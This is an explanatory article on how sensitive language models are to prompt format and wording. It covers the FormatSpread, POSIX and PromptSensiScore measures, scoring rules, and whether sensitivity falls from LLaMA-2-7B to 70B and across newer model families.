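# Prompt format and wording sensitivity across language model sizes

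## What is prompt sensitivity, and what makes a fair comparison across model sizes?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers, scores or answer probabilities change when its prompt, the text it receives and continues, changes but the prompt's meaning does not. Prompt writers make many small choices that no human reader would care about, such as whether to put a colon after a label. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such choices in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using a search algorithm called FormatSpread, a name now usually used for the whole study. One of their tasks, task280, asks whether the stereotype in a short passage concerns gender, profession, race or religion. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, got 4.3% of the questions right with the layout `passage:{}\n answer:{}`, where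 the braces stand for inserted text and `\n` for a line break. When only the colons were removed, it got 82.6% right.

Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model did worse than guessing with the colons in place. It ranked a wrong label above the right one for almost every passage. LLaMA-2-70B, from the same series and ten times the size, was also sensitive to layout, scoring anywhere from 4% to 84% on task280 in a search over 320 layouts. GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI, stayed between 80% and 85%. These results don't show that size made GPT-3.5 steadier, because OpenAI has not published how large it is, and Sclar and colleagues had to score it by a different method. One task and three models would also be too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

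### Parameters, templates and tuning

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and the "7B" in a model's name means it has roughly seven billion of them. This count is an imperfect measure of size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest, only about 19 million parameters sit outside the embedding tables, which convert pieces of words into numbers and back. For most analyses, they recommend counting only the parameters outside those tables. Mixture-of-experts models have both a total parameter count and a much smaller active one, because each piece of text passes through only some parts of the network. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found these models more sensitive than dense ones,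 and checked separately that the smaller active count did not explain the difference.

A template is a fixed prompt pattern with slots that are filled with each test question in turn. Sclar and colleagues built each prompt from an instruction, one or more few-shot examples (questions with their answers filled in) and the question to solve, with its answer left blank. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples. The task280 scores above come from one-shot prompts, with one solved example. The template formats both that example and the new question, so removing the colons changed four labels rather than two.

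LLaMA-2-7B is a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues a prompt in whatever way looks likely. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions with suitable responses, and often on human preferences between responses, so it is much more likely to give the name and stop. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) note in *POSIX* that the chat versions they tested had both kinds of further training, so a difference between a base model and its chat version reflects the combined effect of both. For a base model, the layout is plausibly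 part of the evidence about what kind of document it is continuing, so it is a little less surprising that a colon could matter.

### Format, wording and their neighbours

A change of format alters the layout of a prompt: separators, spacing, capital letters, the way labels appear, and the numbering of options. Sclar and colleagues' rules can turn "Passage:" into "PASSAGE -", or options A and B into I and II, but they never swap "Passage" for a synonym. If the instruction mentions "A or B", that phrase also changes to "I or II" so that the prompt stays coherent.

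A change of wording rephrases the same request. Chatterjee and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 20 paraphrases of each question. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, wrote twelve prompts by hand, three in each of four styles: a plain input, a role for the model, an emotional appeal and an explicit output requirement. These styles go somewhat beyond rewording, because a prompt that specifies the output contains information that the plain version lacks. Part of what Zhuo and colleagues measured may be the value of that information.

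Changing a prompt's format and changing its wording can affect a model to different degrees. Chatterjee and colleagues measured sensitivity with an index called POSIX, which would be zero for a model whose answer probabilities never changed. For LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the index was 1.12 when they changed the template and 0.16 when they paraphrased the question. On open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset, paraphrasing had a slightly larger effect than changing the template (0.25 versus 0.20). A study that varies only format and one that varies only wording could therefore reach different conclusions about model size without either being wrong.

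Some other changes resemble changes in format or wording but are better treated separately. Chatterjee and colleagues also tested spelling errors, altering up to eight word pieces per question. They count the misspelled prompts as having the same intent, which is reasonable, but a typing error damages a prompt, whereas a new layout replaces one good version with another. A wrong letter can also turn one word into a different one. Reordering the solved examples can shift accuracy without changing layout or wording, so Sclar and colleagues fixed the choice and order of examples for each task. Other edits change what the model is asked to do. For example, "Let's think step by step", which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss among prompting strategies in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, asks for written reasoning as well as an answer. A higher score after adding it is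 not evidence of prompt sensitivity, because the request has changed.

Some studies mix these categories. DOVE, a dataset described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), varies delimiters, option labels, instruction wording and solved examples together. This is probably closer to how prompts differ in practice, but it makes it harder to tell which change lowered performance.

### Two ways of scoring a multiple-choice answer

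Comparing scores requires a rule for deciding what the model answered. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains that this is hard to decide because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by limiting the possible answers to a short list.

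Probability ranking does not have the model write anything. The evaluator attaches each valid option to the prompt in turn and reads off how probable the model makes it. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ consisting of the word pieces $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defines the option's log-likelihood as

$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

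and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. On task280 this means comparing the four stereotype labels with one another. Whatever else the model might have written, however probable, plays no part.

Exact prefix matching checks whether the model's generated text begins with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitalization, spaces and line breaks. If the expected answer is "race", then "Race" passes, but "This passage is about race" fails, even though a human marker would accept it. Text that names none of the four options also fails.

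These rules can rank prompts differently. On task280, the layout with colons scored 4.3% under probability ranking and the one without scored 82.6%, but under exact prefix matching they scored 61.2% and 33.2%. This reversal is strange, since a model that writes the right label would normally also rank it first. The two procedures may treat the space before the label differently, but that is a guess. A claim that the colons hurt therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, layout and scoring rule. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that both kinds of rule exaggerate sensitivity.

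Researchers also cannot always choose their scoring rule. Ranking requires the model's probabilities, which many closed models' interfaces do not expose. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks probabilities for open models but relies on generated text for closed ones, and Sclar and colleagues used prefix matching for GPT-3.5. When a table compares an open model with a closed one, the difference in scores may reflect the scoring rules as much as the models.

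### What a fair size comparison holds fixed

An ideal comparison uses two models that differ only in size. A 7B model from one developer and a 70B model from another will usually also differ in training text, vocabulary, design and tuning, any of which could affect how the model responds to an extra colon in the prompt. Comparing sizes within one family, such as LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, removes most of these differences. Qin and colleagues ranked 50 open models by sensitivity and found that no family ranked best throughout, so they compared models within the same series to assess the effect of size.

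The Pythia models illustrate the limits of this control. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens (word pieces) each. That is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model, but only 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. No experiment can hold both the amount of text and the tokens per parameter fixed as size changes, so there isn't really a single "effect of size alone" to find. Instead of Pythia, the main studies of prompt sensitivity tested series such as LLaMA, Qwen and OLMo, whose developers were generally not trying to isolate the effect of size.

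Tuning can also confound size comparisons between chat models, because a developer may tune the large version on different data from the small one, or for longer. Numerical precision can differ too. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-70B with 4-bit quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, so their comparison with LLaMA-2-7B does not isolate the effect of size, even though both models are from the same family.

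The questions, solved examples, scoring rule and number of prompts also have to stay the same across models. The number of prompts matters because sensitivity is often measured as the spread between accuracy under the best format and accuracy under the worst. Adding formats can widen this spread but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. In their main comparison they sampled 10 formats per task, but for separate measurements of LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5 they searched 320. Comparing the 320-format figures with the 10-format ones would make the bigger models look more sensitive because they were tested on more formats.

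When a company does not publish the parameter counts of its closed models, researchers can only compare indirect indicators of size, such as a cheaper product tier against a more expensive one, or an older generation against a newer one. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, compares variants of GPT-5.2 in this way. If the expensive tier is less sensitive to the prompt, its size could explain the difference, but better data or more careful tuning would explain it equally well. Su and colleagues add that closed services may process a prompt in undisclosed ways and route it among several models, so different questions may have reached different models. Sclar and colleagues count GPT-3.5 among the "larger models" that are still sensitive, but of the two models they mention there, only LLaMA-2-70B has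 a published size.

### The two claims

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt format and wording. Zhuo and colleagues report that larger models show "enhanced robustness", and Qin and colleagues find that sensitivity falls systematically with size within a model series. Sclar and colleagues report that sensitivity remains as size increases. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that more parameters do not necessarily reduce it, and Su and colleagues conclude that brittleness "doesn't improve with scale".

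Some of these statements are compatible. Sensitivity can remain in a large model and still be lower than in a small one, and "not necessarily" allows for a reduction in most cases. The sharpest conflict is between Su and colleagues and Qin and colleagues, who measured different things. Su and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and measured how much accuracy changed when they altered the single character separating the solved examples. Qin and colleagues used many more models and five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. They measured how much the influence of particular word combinations on the model's output shifted between templates, rather than how much accuracy changed.

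## How is prompt sensitivity measured?

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model the same questions under several prompts and comparing the results. They can compare the total score under each prompt, the answer to each question, or the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. These methods often give conflicting results, and sometimes they differ on which of two models is less sensitive.

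### Comparing total scores

The simplest measure is the spread. If a model's accuracy on a task is $A_1$ under one prompt, $A_2$ under another and so on up to $A_n$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i$$

For LLaMA-2-7B on task280, removing the colons alone produces a spread of at least 78.3 points. Sclar and colleagues define spread for any numerical score, including output length or toxicity, but they mostly use accuracy.

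Only the best and worst prompts affect the spread. Suppose Model X scores 80% under nine formats and 40% under a tenth, while Model Y scores 80% under five formats and 40% under five others. Both have a spread of 40 points, but a randomly chosen format would give the lower score a tenth of the time with Model X and half the time with Model Y.

The standard deviation across prompts separates these cases. With $\bar{A}$ for the average accuracy, it is

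$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A_i-\bar{A}\right)^2}$$

which comes to 12 points for Model X and 20 for Model Y. When Sclar and colleagues plotted accuracy on 30 tasks under 500 formats each, the median standard deviation was about 4 points.

A single prompt can also account for most of a spread in practice. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) report a spread of 53.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B on AG News, which involves sorting news items by topic. (This is a different Chatterjee from the one behind POSIX.) They tested five prompt variants and calculated the spread over four of them. One of the four moves the instruction away from the text to be sorted, and accuracy under it was 27.6%. The other three averaged 74.7%, so without this variant the spread could not have been more than about 20 points. Another of the four adds three solved examples,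 something Sclar and colleagues hold fixed. The two studies therefore calculate spread over rather different kinds of prompt changes, and their figures are not directly comparable.

Chance also widens the spread. If a model guessed at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy on the best and worst of ten equally good formats would typically differ by about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the number that Sclar and colleagues assume for each task, the gap would be about 5 points. Chance affects the standard deviation too, but the standard deviation doesn't keep growing as researchers add formats.

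### Comparing answers question by question

If a new prompt changes ten of a model's answers from wrong to right and ten others from right to wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Neither spread nor standard deviation reflects those twenty changes. Zhuo and colleagues distinguish between sensitivity at the dataset level, measured by the total score, and at the instance level, measured question by question.

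Results from Hua and colleagues show that a model's overall accuracy can stay nearly constant across prompt templates while its correctness on individual questions varies. They had a second language model judge whether answers from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 were correct. On the science exam ARC-Challenge, accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point across 12 templates. Human annotators then checked 50 of the questions and found that the model got 86% of them right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, this was true of only 52%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That seems fair for overall accuracy, but less so for the 24 GPQA questions that the model got right under some templates and wrong under others.

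Output consistency is the share of questions that a model answers identically under every prompt. If $a_{q,i}$ is the answer to question $q$ under prompt $i$, and there are $N$ questions, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{q,1}=a_{q,2}=\dots=a_{q,n}\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if all the answers match and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs no answer key. Qin and colleagues used it to check their own measure, which tracks the influence of word combinations inside the prompt. The drawback is that consistency is all or nothing. A question on which one prompt in twelve produces a different answer counts just as heavily as one on which the prompts split six to six. Each extra prompt can also only lower the figure, so a consistency of 80% over five templates is less impressive than 80% over twelve.

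Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report a "non-determinism rate" for 13 models. This is the share of questions on which a model receives at least two different labels across paraphrases, which is roughly the complement of consistency. The name is a little confusing, because they ran the models deterministically. Running them this way matters for all of these measures, since a model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same prompt.

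Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points in their tests, but up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting labels. GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is one of the more unstable cases. It was right on 9.1% of questions in their original wording and on 6.8% when the most frequent label across wordings counted as its answer. Accuracy differed by only 2.3 points, but the two labels differed for 21.8% of questions. Gains and losses that cancel out can explain only part of this gap. Factual questions are labeled "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and at most 15.9% of questions (9.1 plus 6.8) can have gained or lost a correct answer. For at least 5.9% of questions, then, the label must have changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted". The 21.8% doesn't include changes from one wrong answer to another, because both are labeled "incorrect".

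These figures also depend on the paraphrases being equivalent. Faghih and colleagues filtered theirs with two automatic checks and then asked people to judge about 1,250 pairs. They agreed that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. A small part of the measured instability could therefore come from paraphrases that changed the question.

The vocabulary is not settled. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use "consistency" for the similarity between a model's predictions on two different questions from the same class. Suppose a model has to label questions by topic, and it always labels one question about a person "person" and another "location", however the prompt is worded. Its output consistency in the sense used above is 100%, but its consistency in Errica and colleagues' sense is zero. Their "sensitivity"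 is closer to the subject here. It is the normalized entropy of the model's predictions across rephrasings of the prompt, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)/\ln C$, where $p(y)$ is the share of rephrasings that lead to label $y$ and $C$ is the number of possible labels. With six labels and 30 rephrasings, an even split between two labels gives 0.39 and a split of 29 to 1 gives 0.08. Output consistency does not distinguish between these two cases.

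### PromptSensiScore

Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore, or PSS, compares the prompts in pairs. Let $Y_{q,i}$ be 1 if the model gets question $q$ right under prompt $i$, and 0 if it gets it wrong. The score for one question is the average difference over all pairs of prompts, and PSS is the average over all questions:

$$S_q = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left|Y_{q,i}-Y_{q,j}\right|}{\binom{n}{2}}, \qquad \text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} S_q$$

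This is the chance that two different prompts, picked at random, lead to one right answer and one wrong answer to the same question.

In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, 11 of 12 prompts lead to the right answer. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which one prompt succeeds and the other fails. The failing prompt forms 11 such pairs, so the score is 11/66, or 0.17. If three prompts fail, there are 3 × 9 = 27 such pairs and the score is 0.41. The score is highest when six prompts succeed and six fail, which gives 36 such pairs and a score of 0.55. With only two prompts there is one pair, so the maximum is 1.

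PSS also applies to open-ended tasks, where $Y$ is a quality grade between 0 and 1. Zhuo and colleagues generally take a PSS below 0.1 to indicate high robustness, though they say some uses, such as help with coding, may need more robustness than that. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same formula and the same 12 templates, so its scores are easier to compare with theirs than most other papers' scores are.

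Because PSS is an average over pairs, it does not tend to rise or fall as researchers draw more prompts from the same pool. This is an advantage over spread and consistency, but averaging also makes a rare, severe failure hard to see. If the one failing prompt in the example failed on every question in the dataset, and the other 11 never failed, the spread would be 100 points and PSS would still be 0.17.

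Neither PSS nor spread detects a change from one wrong answer to another. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero on both, and so does a model that gives a new wrong answer to every prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues object to accuracy-based measures in general for this reason, and would call only the first model insensitive. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 0.0% on SimpleQA both in the original wording and on average across paraphrases. Its spread and PSS there must be about zero, even if its wrong answers changed with the wording.

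*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, calculates a success rate for each question, which is the share of prompts under which the model answers it correctly. It describes models as less sensitive on questions they always get right and on questions they always get wrong. This is reasonable for a single question but awkward when comparing model sizes, because a small model may fail on many more questions than a large one, and low accuracy, like very high accuracy, limits how high PSS can be.

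### Comparing probabilities

POSIX does not use correct answers at all. For each question, Chatterjee and colleagues collect the model's response to every version of the prompt. They then take each response and calculate how probable the model would have made it under each of the other versions. If the prompts are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the responses to them $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the index for one question is

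$$\psi = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\ln\frac{P(y_j\mid x_i)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in response $y_j$. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all questions.

If two prompts produce the same one-token answer, with probability 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other, the index is $|\ln 0.5|$, or about 0.69. The ratio of the probabilities is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, but the logarithm has the same size either way. Accuracy, spread, consistency and PSS all show perfect stability because the answer has not changed. This difference is intentional. Chatterjee and colleagues consider a model sensitive to wording if its confidence in an answer depends on the wording, even when the answer stays the same.

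The index can also be low when the answer changes with the prompt. Suppose a question has two options, and the model prefers A to B by 0.55 to 0.45 under one prompt and B to A by the same margin under the other. The answer changes every time the prompt does, but the index is only $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. If the model had given its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 each time, the index would have been 4.6. POSIX therefore depends heavily on how confident a model is, and it has no upper limit. It also depends only on relative changes in probability, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4.

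Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long responses from scoring higher just for being long, but it can also understate an effect. Chatterjee and colleagues had models generate five tokens for each multiple-choice question. If a new prompt halved the probability of the token that names the option and left the other four unchanged, the index would be 0.14, rather than 0.69 without the division. The wording of a response can also affect the index, because two responses that mean the same thing may have very different probabilities.

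The calculation takes a lot of compute. With one original prompt and 20 variants, scoring every response under all 21 prompts requires 441 probabilities per question. For the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU, that is about six million probabilities for each model and each kind of variation. Like probability ranking, the calculation is impossible with many closed models.

### How the choice of measure can reverse a comparison

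Whether a small or a large model counts as more sensitive can depend on the measure, as an invented example with four questions and two formats shows. The small model gets questions 1 and 2 right under format A, and questions 3 and 4 right under format B. The large model gets all four right under format A and the first three right under format B. To calculate POSIX as well, suppose that each question has two one-token options, and that the small model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.55 and the large model always gives its choice 0.99.

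| Measure | Small model | Large model | Which looks steadier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0 points | 25 points | Small |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 12.5 points | Small |
| Output consistency | 0% | 75% | Large |
| PSS | 1 | 0.25 | Large |
| POSIX | 0.20 | 1.15 | Small |

The small model gets half the questions right under either format, so its total stays the same even though every answer changes. The large model changes only one answer, but that changes its total. These results would suggest that sensitivity rises with size if a researcher compared totals, but that it falls if they counted changed answers. Changes in probability could support either conclusion. If the large model had been only 60% sure of its two answers to question 4, its POSIX would have been 0.10, half that of the small model.

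Gains and losses do not cancel this neatly in real models, but the pattern exists. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added meaningless pseudo-words to questions, rather than changing their format or wording. The average change in performance usually stayed close to zero because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but a measure of instability on individual questions reached 13.6%.

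The best measure depends on the purpose. Someone who publishes benchmark scores may only need a stable total score, but a person who asks a model one question doesn't benefit if the model improves on someone else's question.

Cancellation also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because it requires both right answers to lose and wrong answers to correct. A model with 95% accuracy has few wrong answers, so if a new prompt changes many of its answers, its accuracy has to fall. A model with 50% accuracy has many of both, so its accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. Spread will therefore tend to hide more instability in models with middling accuracy, which are often the smaller models in a family.

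## Does the accuracy gap between formats shrink from 7 to 70 billion parameters?

Sclar and colleagues showed with FormatSpread that LLaMA-2 70B can still lose a lot of accuracy under some prompt layouts, but they did not establish whether it loses more or less than the 7B version. Their detailed figures for the 70B model come from a much wider search for good and bad layouts, and from a compressed copy of the model.

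### How FormatSpread builds its layouts

FormatSpread builds layouts with a grammar, a set of rules for combining interchangeable parts. The basic unit is a field such as `Passage: {}`, which consists of a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (here a colon and a space) and a slot for text. A joining string, such as a line break or ` || `, connects one field to the next. The rules also vary capitalization, the numbering of options and the wrapper around each number or letter, as in `(A)` or `[A]`. With about a dozen separators and roughly as many joining strings, even a prompt with two plain fields has several hundred possible layouts.

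Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. Further rules exclude awkward combinations. For example, if the fields share a line, no field may contain a line break. Sclar and colleagues checked that the grammar could produce the existing layouts of more than 100 tasks.

Few people would write `::` after a label or put `<sep>` between two fields, as some of the layouts do, and a spread that depends on such layouts overstates what an ordinary user would experience. But accuracy can also differ between ordinary layouts. On task1502, the best layout the search found for LLaMA-2-70B was `Input:{} Output:{}`, with 59% accuracy, and the worst was `input {} output {}`, with 45%.

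### Searching for the best and worst layout

Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers for every task and model. Starting from one layout and changing one element at a time for as long as accuracy improves could take fewer, but this only works if neighbouring layouts have related scores. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three layouts, each one change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, as expected if the three scores were in random order.

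They therefore used Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many options. For each layout, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its unknown accuracy. If the model has answered $s_i$ questions correctly and $f_i$ incorrectly under layout $i$, the distribution is

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + s_i,\ \beta + f_i)$$

where $\beta$ is 5 and $\alpha$ normally makes the starting average equal to the accuracy under the task's original layout. If that accuracy is 60%, $\alpha$ is 7.5, since 7.5/(7.5 + 5) = 0.6. Seven right answers out of ten would then raise the layout's average to 14.5/22.5, or 64%.

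In each round, the algorithm draws a random value from every layout's distribution, tests the layout with the highest value on a small batch of new questions, and updates that layout's distribution. Promising layouts therefore get most of the questions, but a layout with few results has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high value for it and tests it again. After half the budget, the algorithm switches to looking for the worst layout, keeping the results it already has.

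With 320 layouts and a budget of 51,200 answers, this search came within 1 point of the true spread on average, while dividing the questions evenly among the layouts missed by 4 points. For LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues used 40,000 answers per task and estimated the error at about 2 points, which is small compared with the spreads they found.

### What the comparison with ten layouts found

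The 53 tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen are multiple choice and 34 are text classification. Sclar and colleagues left out tasks with long instructions or fewer than 1,000 examples, and any task on which LLaMA-2-7B scored zero when given one solved example. Besides GPT-3.5 and the three sizes of LLaMA-2, they tested the open model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

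With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across all combinations of model and number of solved examples. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

The 7.5 figure pools the models, so it cannot show a trend with size. Sclar and colleagues compare the spreads of LLaMA-2-7B with those of the 13B and 70B models on the same tasks in two plots. They conclude that significant spread exists regardless of model size, which does not establish whether it narrowed. The comparison between 7B and 13B is cleaner because only the 70B model ran in 4-bit precision, but the 13B model is less than twice the size of the 7B.

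### Ten layouts against 320

In the wider search of 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. These figures are not directly comparable with the 7.5 from ten layouts, because testing more layouts gives more chances of an unusually high or low score.

The effect of those extra chances is easy to calculate if accuracy across layouts follows a normal distribution. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of $n$ independent draws, in standard deviations, is

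$$d_n = 2n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability. The integral times $n$ is the expected highest draw. Doubling it gives the range because the lowest draw is, on average, equally far below the mean.

| Layouts tested | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected spread if the standard deviation is 4 points |
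|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 12.3 points |
| 100 | 5.02 | 20.1 points |
| 320 | about 5.8 | about 23 points |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the values up to 100 and an approximation that yields 5.8 for 320 draws. This fits the exact value of 6.07 for 500 draws in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*.

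Going from 10 layouts to 320 therefore multiplies the expected spread by about 1.9, even if the model stays the same. A median of 7.5 points would become about 14, so the number of layouts could explain most of the difference between 7.5 and 17.1. Smaller sets of prompts have the same problem. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) warns that its spreads, which cover five wordings, would grow with ten. If scores were normally distributed, the spreads would grow by about a third.

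After this correction, LLaMA-2-70B still looks slightly more sensitive, with a spread of 17.1 points against the pooled figure of 14. But another rough estimate suggests that it is less sensitive than LLaMA-2-7B. The 7B model's median standard deviation across 500 layouts was about 4 points, which, by the table, would mean a spread of about 23 points over 320 layouts.

I would not trust either estimate enough to say which way the trend goes.

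The 7.5 figure combines results from different models and different numbers of solved examples. The 4 figure comes from only 250 questions per layout, so chance could affect it more. Accuracy also doesn't follow a normal distribution, since it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If a task's accuracy already varies by 70 points across ten layouts, the spread has little room to grow.

LLaMA-2-70B's 4-bit precision adds further uncertainty, and the direction of its effect is unclear. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantized models often withstood adversarial coding prompts better than the originals. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) shows that the effect of quantization can vary a lot between prompts. Quantizing SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, lowered its rate of biased answers by 3 points under one prompt and by 32 under another, so quantization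 alone shifted the difference between the two rates by 29 points.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B were tested on the same tasks and the same number of formats. A quarter of the tasks had a spread of 14.8 points or more for GPT-3.5, and 29.2 or more for LLaMA-2-70B. The two models were scored differently, but Sclar and colleagues used exact prefix matching for GPT-3.5, which generally produced larger spreads in their other tests. GPT-3.5 was therefore probably less sensitive to format, but its size is unknown, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

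The claim that sensitivity remains holds for LLaMA-2-70B. On task214, a choice between two options, its accuracy was 92% under the best layout and 4% under the worst. Guessing would give 50%, so under the worst layout it chose the wrong option almost every time. Its smallest spreads are weak evidence that it handles layout changes well. On five tasks with five options each, it scored between 20% and 28% under both its best and worst layouts. Layout could hardly lower its accuracy because it was already close to guessing.

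### Layouts can reverse a comparison between sizes

Changing the layout can also change which model size scores higher. If LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beats the other by at least 2 points on a task and both then switch to another layout, there is a 14.1% probability that the loser wins by at least 2 points. Sclar and colleagues found that in 76% of these reversals, both the original lead and the reversed lead were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain most of them.

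The corresponding probability was 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, which are about the same size but come from different developers. The comparison between models that differed fivefold in size was therefore no more robust to a change in prompt format.

A layout that suits a small model does not reliably suit a larger one. When LLaMA-2-7B did better under one of two layouts, LLaMA-2-13B did better under the same one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was only 61% between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. These figures probably understate agreement on large differences in accuracy, because many pairs of layouts will have nearly equal accuracy, and which one scores higher is then mostly chance. Still, a researcher who picks the best layout for the 7B model and uses it for every size may give the small model an advantage.

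Later work found similar disagreement among other models. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) found no consistent template preferences across models on MMLU. For most of the models it tested, the accuracy spread between templates averaged around 10 points within a subject but was smaller for MMLU as a whole, probably because a template that helps in one subject can hurt in another. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), plain text was the worst format for Claude Haiku at a context length of 128,000 tokens and the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000. The different context lengths may explain part of this difference, since the best format for Gemini Flash changed with context length.

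### Newer model families up to 9 billion parameters

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this experiment with eight newer models. They used 52 of its 53 tasks, leaving out task190 because of labelling errors, and built their layouts from the same kinds of parts. Each prompt contained two solved examples. They scored every model both by probability ranking and by greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most likely token at each step and its complete answer must match the expected one.

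They report the standard deviation of accuracy across layouts, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Standard deviation, probability ranking | Standard deviation, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 points | 6 points |
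| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 points | 7 points |

Under probability ranking, the largest model in each family was the steadiest, with a standard deviation a third to a half lower than the smallest model's. Under greedy decoding this advantage disappeared, and the largest Gemma and Qwen models were slightly less steady than the smaller ones. The larger models may have become more consistent in which option they preferred, but not in writing that option exactly as the scoring rule required. Chatbot users see written answers, so the greedy decoding results are arguably closer to their experience.

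The improvement under probability ranking is also uneven. Llama and Qwen models improved only between their middle and largest sizes. The Llama release also changes from 3.2 to 3.1 between those sizes, so size may not be the only cause.

Batch Calibration removes some of the sensitivity without adding parameters. It estimates how strongly a model favours each label on average over a batch of questions, then subtracts that preference. It significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models. This suggests that a bad layout often pushes a model towards one label whatever the question, rather than destroying its ability to tell the questions apart. The correction works less well when one label really is much more common than the others.

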